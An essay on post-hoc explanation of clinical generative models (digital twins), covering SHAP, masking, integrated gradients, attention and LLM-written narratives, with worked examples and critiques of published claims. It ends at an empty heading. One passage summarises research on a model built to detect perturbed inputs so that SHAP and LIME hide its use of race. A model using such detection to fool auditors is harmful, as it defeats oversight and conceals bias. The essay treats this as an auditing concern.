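# Post-hoc explanation and intrinsically interpretable architectures in clinical generative models

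## What is a clinical generative model, and what does it mean to explain one?

A clinical generative model is a statistical model that learns a probability distribution over patient data and can draw samples from it. Given one patient's clinical data, it can simulate many possible versions of that patient's next year. Researchers use such models to forecast disease, to estimate how a trial participant would have fared on placebo, and to make artificial records that stand in for real ones. Most current examples are neural networks with a few thousand to more than a hundred million parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing about how the network arrives at its output by reading them. To explain how a model works, researchers must either apply a separate method after training or build the model from parts whose functions they fixed beforehand.

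### From a risk score to a distribution

The usual product of medical prediction is a risk score: a function takes a patient's data *x* and returns one number, say the probability of a stroke within ten years. Many medical AI systems still return static labels or scores of this sort, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, point out. A generative model has a much larger output. Write *y*(*t*) for everything measured at time *t*, and the model represents

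$$p(y(t_1), y(t_2), \dots, y(t_T) \mid x),$$

the joint distribution of all the future measurements given the patient, or *p*(future | patient) for short.

A generative model can still provide a risk score. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes the standard workflow for health records, in which the model takes the record up to the present and samples *n* continuations of it. The simplest estimate of a patient's risk is the share of continuations in which the event occurs. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for intensive care, estimating the risk of 19 outcomes from 50 simulated futures per patient. Its average AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not) was 0.836, against 0.834 for the best of 144 models trained for the specific tasks. So simulating whole futures need not make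 a model worse at ranking patients, though a model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are all too high or too low.

The futures in *p*(future | patient) come from records of patients whom clinicians were treating as they saw fit. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* that models trained on such records can fail to separate the biology of the disease from the habits of the clinicians. A realistic sample is therefore weak evidence about what a different treatment would do.

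The word "twin" also has more than one meaning. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) defines a clinical digital twin broadly enough to include mechanistic simulations of physiology and drug action. Generative modellers use the term more narrowly, and their usage has changed. In *Generating Digital Twins with Multiple Sclerosis Using Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2020), each simulated trajectory is a twin, and one patient's twins share baseline values, diverge afterwards and together represent the distribution of trajectories. *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling* (Unlearn.AI, 2024) uses "twin" for the whole distribution. The second usage is more convenient, so here a digital twin is the set of simulated trajectories for one patient. A synthetic cohort reproduces the statistics of a group without mirroring any single member, a distinction that *Next-generation synthetic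 trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* also draws.

### Five ways to build one

A *variational autoencoder* consists of an encoder, which compresses each record into a few latent variables (quantities inside the model that are not observed in the data), and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from them. Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022), in *Interpretable generative deep learning*, explain that training pushes the latent variables towards a normal distribution, so one can then generate a new record by drawing random values and running the decoder on them. *Enhancing Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Through Data Augmentation* used TVAE, a version for tables, to make extra patient records. About 98% of TVAE's synthetic values passed the study's check for clinically acceptable ranges, compared with 91% for a competing model of the type described next.

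That rival, CTGAN, is a *generative adversarial network*. A generator turns random numbers into fake records, and a discriminator classifies each record in a mixture of fake and real ones. The discriminator's errors are then used to train the generator, and the cycle repeats many times; *Generative models and synthetic data in clinical prediction models* describes the steps. Adversarial networks were the most common design in the 37 studies of synthetic health tables that *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* reviewed, followed by variational autoencoders. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effect from original RCTs* (2025) replaced missing trial patients with CTGAN's output, did this 999 times, and averaged the treatment effects, which takes almost no computation once the model exists. According to *Toward Valid Generative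 Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025), a trial team might want artificial controls because privacy rules may forbid sharing the real control group or because that group may be too small.

To train a *diffusion model*, developers add noise to real records step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to undo the corruption. To generate a new record, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. *SynEHR* (2026) describes diffusion as a strong recent alternative for tables and health records. Examples include *CDMT-EHR* (2026), which handles time series that mix numbers and categories, and the model in *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer* (Yan, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026). So far, these models have mainly been used to produce synthetic records.

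An *energy-based model* assigns a number, the energy *U*, to every possible combination of values, and low energy means high probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-U(y \mid x)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute *Z* for a realistic model, so sampling uses a chain of small random updates that gradually converges to the right distribution. Unlearn generates its twins for clinical trials with a model of this family, the neural Boltzmann machine, in which separate networks set the centre, precision and correlations of the output. The company trained one such model for each of 13 diseases. The Alzheimer's model was trained on data from 25,212 patients and has about 130,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

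Last, the *autoregressive transformer*, the architecture behind chatbots, with medical events in place of word fragments. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, define a record for this purpose as a sequence of events, each with a time, a type and a value. The model samples the next event given all the earlier ones, appends it, and repeats. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) builds timelines this way, and the probability of a whole timeline *s* is just the product of the steps:

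$$p(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The best-known example is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained on 402,799 UK Biobank participants in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. The model estimates a daily rate for death and for each of more than a thousand diseases, and these rates can be used to sample which event happens next and when. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,000 people. In the first simulated year, 17% of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. Twenty years on, under 14% were correct. A single simulated life therefore has little predictive value, but the simulations are informative in aggregate, since the average disease rates across a population tracked the observed ones well.

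*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a transformer trained on 667 kinds of measurement. Given a measurement and a future date, HealthFormer predicts the full distribution for that measurement in one pass, without sampling the events in between.

The model family affects what there is to explain. A transformer outputs explicit probabilities for the next event, so a method can directly measure how each earlier event changed them. An adversarial network only generates samples. It has no formula for the probability of a record, so every statement about its distribution is an estimate from those samples. A variational autoencoder has a compact internal summary, its latent variables, but Treppner and colleagues stress how hard it is to relate these to anything a biologist measures.

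### One patient, a thousand futures

A hypothetical patient with Alzheimer's disease has a baseline score of 20 on the ADAS-Cog, a test of memory, language and other mental skills on which higher scores are worse. A model draws 1,000 simulated values for her score in 12 months, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6.

The obvious question about this output is why its *mean* is 25, a worsening of five points, when another patient with the same baseline might get 22. Most explanations in the literature answer a question of this form, because a mean is a single number, which is what standard tools are designed to explain. SHAP, for instance, divides an output among the inputs.

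But the *spread* matters at least as much to her. If the simulated scores follow a bell curve, about 200 of the 1,000 are at or below 20, meaning no decline at all, and about 200 are at 30 or above. With a standard deviation of 3 and the same mean, each of those groups would shrink to about 48. An input can widen the spread and leave the mean alone, as a missing test result might, and then an account of the mean would give that input no weight whatever. (The spread of 6 also has nothing to do with how many samples one draws. The mean of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 6/√1000, about 0.2 points; drawing a million would pin down the model's mean more tightly and leave the patient's future just as uncertain.)

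For a whole trial, the predicted spread has two sources, which Unlearn separates with the law of total variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term comes from differences between patients' predicted means, and the second from the uncertainty about each patient. Suppose the means across a trial have a standard deviation of 4, and each patient's predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 6. The trial's predicted standard deviation is then √(16 + 36), or about 7.2. A model could get this total right while understating the differences between patients and overstating the uncertainty about each one, and checking only the total would not reveal the error.

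Another thing to explain is the *link between variables*. Suppose the model also simulates a score for daily living. If it drew this score and the ADAS-Cog score independently, each could look perfect on its own, yet some simulated patients would still manage their own finances after losing most of their memory. Explaining the ADAS-Cog score alone would not reveal this problem.

Models can also differ in the *path over time*. One model reaches 25 by a steady loss of about 0.4 points a month, while another stays flat until month nine and then drops. Their 12-month distributions may be identical, but a trial with a six-month interim analysis would get quite different results from them.

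So a request to explain the model's prediction is incomplete until somebody has said which of these features of the distribution is at issue.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is *local* if it concerns one patient (why did the model output 25 for her?) and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour across all patients (how does the predicted decline depend on baseline score?). Most of the literature uses local explanations. Among studies of neural networks that read clinical text, *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counted 37 that used local methods and 5 that used global ones.

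A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model that a separate method produces without changing the model. An *intrinsically interpretable model* has a structure that gives its parts roles or meanings a person can inspect.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Huang and colleagues follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in using "interpretable" for models that are understandable by design and "explainable" for models explained after the fact. Yet they classify attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer weighs its earlier inputs, as "interpretable", although nothing in a transformer's design makes those weights reasons for its predictions. Unlearn promises to explore its models' "interpretability" through sensitivity analyses, but reports the results under the heading "Model Explainability". Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability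 for High-stakes Domains*, found that "ante-hoc", a common synonym for intrinsic, was applied to several incompatible ideas. "Explainable" on its own is best dropped because some post-hoc method will run on any model, so the term excludes none of them, but "interpretable" is worth keeping for the intrinsic case only.

The most important distinction is between *faithful* and *plausible* explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to the reader. Suppose a post-hoc method attributes most of the patient's five-point decline to her baseline score. A neurologist would find this plausible, but it would be false if the network was responding to which of her tests were missing, because certain gaps in the training data marked studies that had enrolled sicker people. Unlearn trains its network for filling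 in missing values separately from its forecasting networks so that the forecasts do not depend on such patterns. A clinician's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Unlearn reports that its SHAP values generally agree with domain knowledge, which is reassuring about plausibility, but the same would be true of a method that returned the textbook answer whatever the model did.

Sokol and Vogt give good reasons not to equate intrinsic explanations with faithful ones, or post-hoc explanations with merely plausible ones. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful. For example, one can rerun the model with the patient's baseline score set to 15, then 20, then 25, and plot the mean each time. The resulting curve is true of the model by construction, although it covers only one patient and one input. A faithful explanation can also mislead its reader. A decision tree is as transparent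 as models get, yet Sokol and Vogt cite a finding that people shown one tend to name the variable at the top as the most important, though it may not be.

### Who is asking

Whether an explanation is any good depends on who wants it and for what, and at least four groups have a claim.

Developers want to find faults. They need to know whether 6 is the right spread for this patient and, if it isn't, which part of the model to fix. They can accept an explanation that no outsider would understand, as long as it is faithful. Headline metrics are often not enough for this purpose. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that a predictor of kidney disease trained on synthetic records performed about as well as one trained on real records, but an analysis split by sex found inconsistencies that the standard metrics did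 not show. Shmatko and colleagues used post-hoc methods to find biases that Delphi-2M had picked up from its training data.

A clinician making a decision about one patient needs to know which of the patient's findings led to the 25, whether the model has left out something she can see in the room, and how wide the range is. She has little time, and a plausible explanation is easy to accept, so an unfaithful one probably does more harm here than it would with a developer who can test it.

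Regulators assess a fixed version of a model for a stated use, and they consider individual patients mainly as members of groups. They should therefore be more interested in global questions, such as whether the model behaves the same way across ages, sexes and clinics, and whether anyone altered it after seeing the trial's results. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* describes a procedure that would help with the second question, in which a team trains and validates the model on historical data, locks it, and only then applies it to the current trial. An auditor can check that the model was locked without understanding its parameters.

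The patient's own questions are simpler. She may ask how likely she is to be no worse in a year. According to the model, the chance is about one in five. Answering her requires no explanation method, only a count of the samples and some confidence that the counts match what happens to people like her. She may also ask what she could do to change the number. An input that shifts the forecast may have no effect on the disease, so a list of influential inputs usually doesn't answer this question, even though it appears to.

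## How are these models explained after training, and where do the explanations fail?

Almost every post-hoc method explains a single number, so anyone who wants to explain a distribution has to pick a number first. It might be the mean of the simulated scores, their standard deviation, or the share of them above some threshold. If *T* is the chosen summary, the method works on an ordinary function of the patient's data,

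$$F(x) = T\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

and whatever *T* discards is gone before the explaining starts. In code this takes one line, which makes it easy to forget.

### SHAP

SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that the members join one at a time, and that each member's share be the amount the winnings change when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this method to machine learning, treating the inputs as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

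Write *N* for the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) for the value one would expect of *F* knowing only the inputs in a subset *S*. The contribution of input *i* is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The contributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *v*(∅), the difference between this patient's output and the average output. This property, called completeness, accounts for much of SHAP's appeal.

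SHAP needs the model's output when only some inputs are known, but a neural network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill them in. *Interventional* SHAP takes the missing values from other patients at random, regardless of the known inputs, while *conditional* SHAP takes them from patients who match this one on the known inputs.

Suppose the same blood test reaches the model from two databases, as inputs *a* and *b*, so that *b* always equals *a*. The network outputs 4*a* and ignores *b*. Both inputs average 0 across the reference patients, and the patient in question has *a* = *b* = 1. With two inputs, the formula comes down to

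$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big].$$

In both versions, *v*(∅) = 0 and *v*({*a*}) = *v*({*a*, *b*}) = 4, but *v*({*b*}) differs. In the interventional version, knowing *b* leaves *a* at its average of 0, so *v*({*b*}) = 0. The contribution of *a* is therefore ½·4 + ½·4 = 4, and the contribution of *b* is 0. In the conditional version, knowing that *b* = 1 implies that *a* = 1, so *v*({*b*}) = 4. The contribution of *a* is then ½·4 + ½·0 = 2, and the contribution of *b* is also 2.

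Both results are valid, but they answer different questions. A developer who wants to know what the network uses should prefer 4 and 0, because deleting *b* would change nothing. Someone asking which facts about the patient carry the information behind the forecast could reasonably accept 2 and 2. A chart labelled "SHAP values" could show either kind of result, and when real inputs partially overlap, nobody can tell which from the chart alone.

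*Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling* reports SHAP values for three key outcomes in each of Unlearn's 13 diseases. It doesn't specify the version of SHAP, the reference patients, or the quantity being explained, *T*, which is presumably the predicted mean. The Alzheimer's model has 76 inputs, which form 2⁷⁶ subsets (about 7.6 × 10²²), so any general-purpose implementation has to sample from them.

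Unlearn then condensed the results further by taking the absolute values of each patient's contributions, dividing them by their total so that they summed to one, and averaging these shares across patients. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect, and dividing by each patient's own total removes its size. For example, suppose baseline severity adds 4 points to one patient's forecast and age subtracts 1, while for another patient severity subtracts 0.1 points and age adds 0.4. The shares are 80/20 and 20/80, which average to 50/50, even though severity moves the forecast by 2.05 points on average and age by only 0.7. These charts can therefore show that a model relies heavily on baseline severity, but not whether it predicts faster or slower decline for sicker patients.

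SHAP is easier to apply to Delphi-2M, the transformer that forecasts more than a thousand diseases. The model outputs explicit daily rates, so *F* can be the logarithm of one disease's rate, which can be computed without sampling futures. Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP to measure the influence of earlier diagnoses on these rates. Because *F* is a logarithm, a contribution of 0.69 doubles the rate and one of −0.69 halves it. Their analysis revealed clusters of related diseases and showed how their influence on later health changes with time. But *F* here covers only one disease at one moment, whereas a simulated life from 60 to 80 covers many such moments. An early diagnosis may matter mainly because it makes later ones more likely, and an attribution for the rate at age 60 omits that indirect effect.

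### Masking an input

Masking is simpler. Unlearn hides one baseline variable from every patient, generates the twins again, and checks how much worse they fit. It measures fit by the correlation, across held-out patients, between the observed outcome and the mean of each patient's twin. The model can still run with a variable hidden because a separate network fills in missing inputs from the ones that are present.

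*T* reduces each twin to its mean, and the correlation then reduces the whole cohort to one number. Correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale, so it would stay the same if hiding a variable made every forecast three points too pessimistic. It would also stay the same if every predicted spread doubled, because *T* keeps only the mean.

Masking worsened forecasts less in Parkinson's disease than in the other neurodegenerative diseases. Its effect was also relatively small in the immunology models, where an outcome's baseline value dominates its forecast. Unlearn's paper points out that masking measures only the effect of *other* variables on an outcome, so it misses this influence, whereas SHAP can include the outcome's own baseline. However, SHAP doesn't account for whether the forecast was accurate. An input can have a large SHAP value because the network relies on it wrongly,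 in which case masking it wouldn't worsen the forecast and might even improve it.

Masking assigns zero importance to both copies of the duplicated blood test, *a* and *b*, although hiding the pair would ruin the forecast. When only *a* is hidden, a good imputation network restores it from *b*. Hiding only *b* changes nothing because the forecast never used it. A score of zero is right for a trial team deciding whether it can skip one expensive test, but it is wrong for *a* as a description of what the network computes, since the forecast does use *a*.

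### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. It can be misleading on its own, because an input that has already pushed the output to a plateau has a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference patient *x′* to the actual patient *x*:

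$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The contributions again add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). For the duplicated test, with a reference of zero, they are 4 and 0.

The method needs a differentiable *F*, which is not always available when the model's distribution is sampled. For example, Unlearn's sampler uses hidden units that flip between −1 and +1, and ordinary gradients do not pass through these flips. A transformer's inputs are discrete events, so developers usually differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent them.

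Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, describe a complete pipeline that turns gradients into written explanations. Their system, GITO, forecasts the blood pressure of intensive-care patients under different treatments. They trained it on squared error, so it outputs one expected trajectory per treatment. Because it draws no samples, it isn't a generative model in the sense used here. But the explanation pipeline doesn't depend on this, and a team could apply the same steps to the mean of a digital twin.

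GITO computes integrated gradients for each hour of the forecast, using the cohort's average patient as the reference. It then averages each input's contributions over the hours, so if an input raises the early forecast and lowers the late one, its contributions can cancel out. Finally, it converts the averages into shares with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each average and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

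The softmax is an odd choice for this job. Take three inputs with contributions of +2, 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which makes the shares 87%, 12% and 2%. The input that lowered the forecast by two units ranks below the one that did nothing. The shares also depend on the units. Divide all three contributions by ten, as a change of scale would, and they become 40%, 33% and 27%. (Captions in the paper describe the top variables as ranked by magnitude, which would avoid the sign problem in the ranking, but the published formula applies the softmax to the raw scores.)

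In the paper's case study of a patient with septic shock, the five leading inputs were respiratory rate (with a share of 0.25), heart rate (0.22), tidal volume (0.20), vascular resistance (0.18) and oxygen saturation (0.15). The published formula covers all the inputs, but these five shares alone sum to 1.00, so somebody presumably rescaled them. The same procedure would give five inputs with no influence a share of 0.20 each. Under the formula, the gap between 0.25 and 0.15 corresponds to a difference of ln(0.25/0.15), about 0.5, between the raw scores. The shares don't preserve the units of those scores, so readers can't tell from them whether that difference is large or trivial.

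### Attention weights

A transformer processes a patient's history by mixing information from earlier events. At each step it compares a query vector *q* with a key vector *k* for every earlier event *j*, and the attention weights are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The model then adds up a further vector for each event, multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive, sum to one and come free with every prediction, so it is tempting to show them to people as importance scores.

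Attention weights don't show the size of the values they multiply. If one diagnosis has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the next layer, so the diagnosis with the lower weight contributes more. Real models also have many layers, each with several sets of weights, and after the first layer every position already contains information from other events.

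Attention weights can be read without choosing a *T* to reduce the forecast to one number, but then they don't explain any particular feature of the forecast. The same weights accompany the predicted rates of stroke and asthma. Producing a single chart still requires choosing a step in the simulated future and usually averaging over layers.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the practice on text classifiers, including some that read hospital notes. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and for many texts they could find quite different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that weights which somebody alters for a single text are not weights a trained model would necessarily produce. That's a fair objection to the second finding. It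 doesn't turn the weights into measured effects, though, and none of this work used generative models of patients. (Sparse autoencoders, which decompose the activations themselves, are a separate approach.)

### Narratives from attribution scores

Zhang and colleagues say they added the last stage of GITO because a list of five shares isn't much use at the bedside. The system gives GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, the five leading inputs with each one's current value, moving average and trend. It also provides three charts, which show the vital signs, the patient's blood pressure history with treatments marked, and the forecasts under four treatment plans. Under the prompt, GPT-4o must write a structured summary, include approximate figures when comparing plans, and avoid calling one plan better when the difference is negligible. It must also give each plan a preference score, with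 the scores summing to 100%.

GPT-4o's four-paragraph output for the septic shock patient is mostly sensible medicine, but it is much less closely based on GITO's computation than it appears. For example, GITO computed heart rate's share of 0.22, but GPT-4o itself added that the rising trend may be compensatory. It would have said something similar about any rising heart rate.

The text also attributes the steep forecast under vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to "the patient's previous responsiveness" to them. Earlier vasopressor treatment isn't among the five inputs. The history chart given to GPT-4o showed it, and it may well be the reason for the forecast, but nothing in the attribution scores supports the claim. A more basic problem is that the scores divide up the predicted blood pressure, while the recommendation depends on *differences* between forecasts. Explaining why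 one plan looks better than another would require defining *F* as the forecast under one plan minus the forecast under the other.

The preference scores were 40% for vasopressors, 30% for no treatment, 20% for ventilation and 10% for both. GPT-4o wrote these percentages, so they aren't probabilities from GITO, although the text calls them the model's preference distribution. The clinicians chose not to escalate vasopressors, and the patient recovered. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the system's reasoning because the forecast without treatment also showed recovery. However, this is only one patient, and the clinicians didn't choose the option with the highest score.

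Generating the explanation again might produce different text. The methods section reports a language model temperature of 0, but the appendix reports 0.7 for the worked case, and a higher temperature makes the wording more random. An automatic check confirms that the output has four paragraphs and that the scores sum to 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the explanations for factual accuracy against clinical guidelines and that they can't rule out invented content. Even medically accurate explanations might not be faithful to GITO, and testing that would require comparing the text with the model's own behaviour, for example by removing the vasopressor history and seeing whether the steep forecast goes away.

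### What an attribution of the mean leaves out

Two patients can both have a predicted mean of 25 on the ADAS-Cog, with a standard deviation of 3 for one and 9 for the other. If the simulated scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 31 is about 2.3% for the first patient and 25% for the second. An attribution of the mean divides the difference between 25 and the average forecast among the model's inputs. That difference is the same for both patients, and their attributions may well be identical. The attributions cannot show that the second patient is about eleven times as likely to score above 31.

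Suppose a small invented model predicts a mean of 20 + 5*s*, where *s* is 1 for a patient with severe symptoms and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 3 + 6*m*, where *m* is 1 if a certain biomarker is missing and 0 otherwise. Both patients have severe symptoms, and the one with the wide spread is missing the biomarker. For both patients, SHAP for the mean attributes 5 points to severity and 0 to the missing biomarker, relative to a reference patient with *s* = *m* = 0.

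Now let *F* be the chance of exceeding 31. The reference patient's chance is about 0.01%. Severity alone would raise it to 2.3%, a missing biomarker alone to 11.1%, and the two together to 25.2%. Putting these values into the Shapley formula for the second patient, severity contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2.3 - 0.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(25.2 - 11.1) \approx 8$$

percentage points, and the missing biomarker contributes the remaining 17. An input with no weight at all in the usual chart accounts for two thirds of this patient's risk.

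This required changing only *T*, not SHAP itself. Attribution methods can therefore handle at least some uncertainty, but people habitually use them to explain only the mean. Explaining more than the mean takes much more work, and someone has to choose which quantities matter. Unlearn's Alzheimer's model has 54 outputs, and its example twins cover eight follow-up visits. That makes 864 means and standard deviations to explain, each with 76 contributions, and 11,448 correlations between pairs of outputs at the same visit.

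The mean is often a small part of what a twin contains. In most of the neurodegenerative diseases Unlearn modeled, the correlation between observed outcomes and twin means was between 0.3 and 0.5. Squaring these correlations shows that the means account for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between patients. The spread can also grow faster than the mean, as it does in an example twin Unlearn generated from made-up baseline data for an 80-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease. His predicted score for remembering instructions goes from 1.4 ± 0.5 at three months to 2.7 ± 1.8 at two years. The paper describes no attribution for the spread.

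### Patients who could not exist

Interventional SHAP runs the model on hybrid records that combine some of a patient's values with values from someone else. The Alzheimer's model might receive a record of a man who doesn't know what year it is but has a perfect score on an overall dementia rating. No such man was in the training data, so his forecast depends on how the fitted function happens to behave far from any real patient, yet it has as much weight in the average as the others. Integrated gradients has a similar problem because the straight line from an average patient to a real one can pass through impossible inputs, such as a patient who is 60% male.

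Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can exploit this deliberately. LIME is another attribution method, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on perturbed copies of one case. They built a classifier that first detected whether a record was real or perturbed, then based its decision on race for real records and on a harmless input for perturbed ones. Because LIME and SHAP mostly query perturbed copies, their explanations pointed to the harmless input. The attack worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

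The paper's experiments attacked classifiers for tasks such as credit and criminal risk, not generative models of patients. But the attack requires only that an explanation method query the model with unrealistic inputs, so a digital twin company could also try it to hide its use of a variable. An auditor with access to the code could find the detector, but SHAP charts alone would not reveal it.

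Conditional SHAP avoids the hybrids, and generative models are well suited to it because they already do something close to drawing plausible values for missing inputs. Unlearn's imputation network only partly meets this need. It returns a single best guess for each missing value, but conditional SHAP needs a range of possible values whenever the forecast depends nonlinearly on the input. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to inputs that the network ignores if they correlate with inputs it uses, as in the blood test example. Developers therefore have to choose between the two errors. For finding out what a network computes, the hybrids seem the less serious problem, provided somebody checks how unrealistic they are.

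### Noise and disagreement

When *F* comes from simulation, each *v*(*S*) has a sampling error. SHAP takes differences between these values. With a standard deviation of 6, the difference between two means of 1,000 draws each has a standard error of 0.27 points, so an input whose true contribution is 0.3 points would be hard to distinguish from one with no effect. With 100 draws each, the standard error rises to 0.85 points. Estimates of small probabilities are even less reliable. An outcome with a 2% chance appears in about 20 of 1,000 draws, and a fresh set could easily contain 15 or 25.

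SHAP values are noisy because SHAP samples subsets of features and reference patients. An ordinary risk classifier gives the same output each time for a given patient, so this sampling is the only source of noise. A model that simulates its output adds simulation error, which makes an error bar on each contribution even more necessary. Averaging over many subsets reduces both kinds of noise, and reusing the same random numbers on both sides of a comparison can reduce them much further.

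Removing the noise would not make the methods agree. For the duplicated blood test, with exact arithmetic throughout, the results are:

| Method | Input *a* | Input *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4 | 0 |
| Masking, gap filled with zero | 4 | 0 |
| Masking, gap filled from the other input | 0 | 0 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular post-hoc methods often disagreed on real tabular, text and image data, including on which inputs mattered most. They too studied classifiers. The table suggests that some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly answer different questions, but that doesn't help a clinician who sees only one row and doesn't know the others exist.

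### Random networks and an impossibility theorem

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients passed, but some methods failed badly. Guided Backpropagation, then a popular way to highlight the important parts of an image, gave nearly the same highlights for the randomized network as for the trained one, because it was mostly tracing edges in the image.

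The equivalent test for a digital twin would be easy to run, since it only requires training the model on records with the outcomes shuffled among patients and then recomputing the SHAP charts. If baseline severity still ranked first, in similar proportions, the charts would reflect the inputs rather than the disease model. Unlearn's paper reports no such test.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is both complete (in the sense above) and linear (the attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions). For model classes as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output.

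One input is enough to see why. Suppose the reference value is 0, the patient has *a* = 1, and there are two candidate models:

$$F_1(a) = a, \qquad F_2(a) = 3a - 2a^2.$$

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 for the patient, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in each case. Lowering *a* to 0.9 reduces the first model's output to 0.9 but raises the second's to 1.08. A patient who asks whether lowering this value would improve her forecast should therefore get opposite answers depending on the model, even though the attributions are the same.

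Unlike the experiments on classifiers, this result applies directly to generative models, because once *T* has turned the distribution into a number, *F* is a function like any other. But the theorem shows only what *can* happen in a flexible class of models. Unlearn's networks are small, and it penalises large weights in training, so their curves may be far gentler than *F*₂. That would have to be checked for each model.

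### The claim of 30–40% fidelity

In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) pooled 67 studies of medical imaging and wrote that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity to what models actually do. Their own results support that range only for SHAP. Their table gives a fidelity of 0.38 for SHAP, 0.81 for LIME and 0.54 for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image. The abstract repeats these values and describes LIME as superior.

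Singh and colleagues define fidelity as the correlation between the importance scores for parts of an image and how much the prediction changes when those parts are covered. A correlation of 0.38 therefore does not mean that 38% of explanations are right. Yet they conclude that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. Subtracting the three fidelity scores from one gives 62%, 46% and 19%, so even wrongly treating the scores as percentages does not reproduce that range.

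Their stability results have a similar problem. After 10% noise was added to the images, the rank correlation between old and new SHAP scores was 0.89 in radiology and 0.42 in ophthalmology, which they describe as degradations of 11% and 53%. The 11% is the drop from a perfect correlation of 1. Calculated the same way, the ophthalmology figure should be 58%. The 53% is the relative drop from radiology's 0.89 to ophthalmology's 0.42. The reference list has 38 entries, too few to identify the 67 pooled studies.

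Even exact Shapley values can disagree with a test that masks one region at a time. If a model outputs 1 when either of two findings is present, and a patient has both, SHAP gives each finding ½, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output. A low correlation may therefore mean that SHAP describes the model badly, or only that it measures something different from the test. The pooled studies all concerned classification or detection in images, so they provide no estimate of how faithful SHAP is for models that simulate patients, and the 30–40% figure shouldn't be used for such models.

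### What can be said in defence

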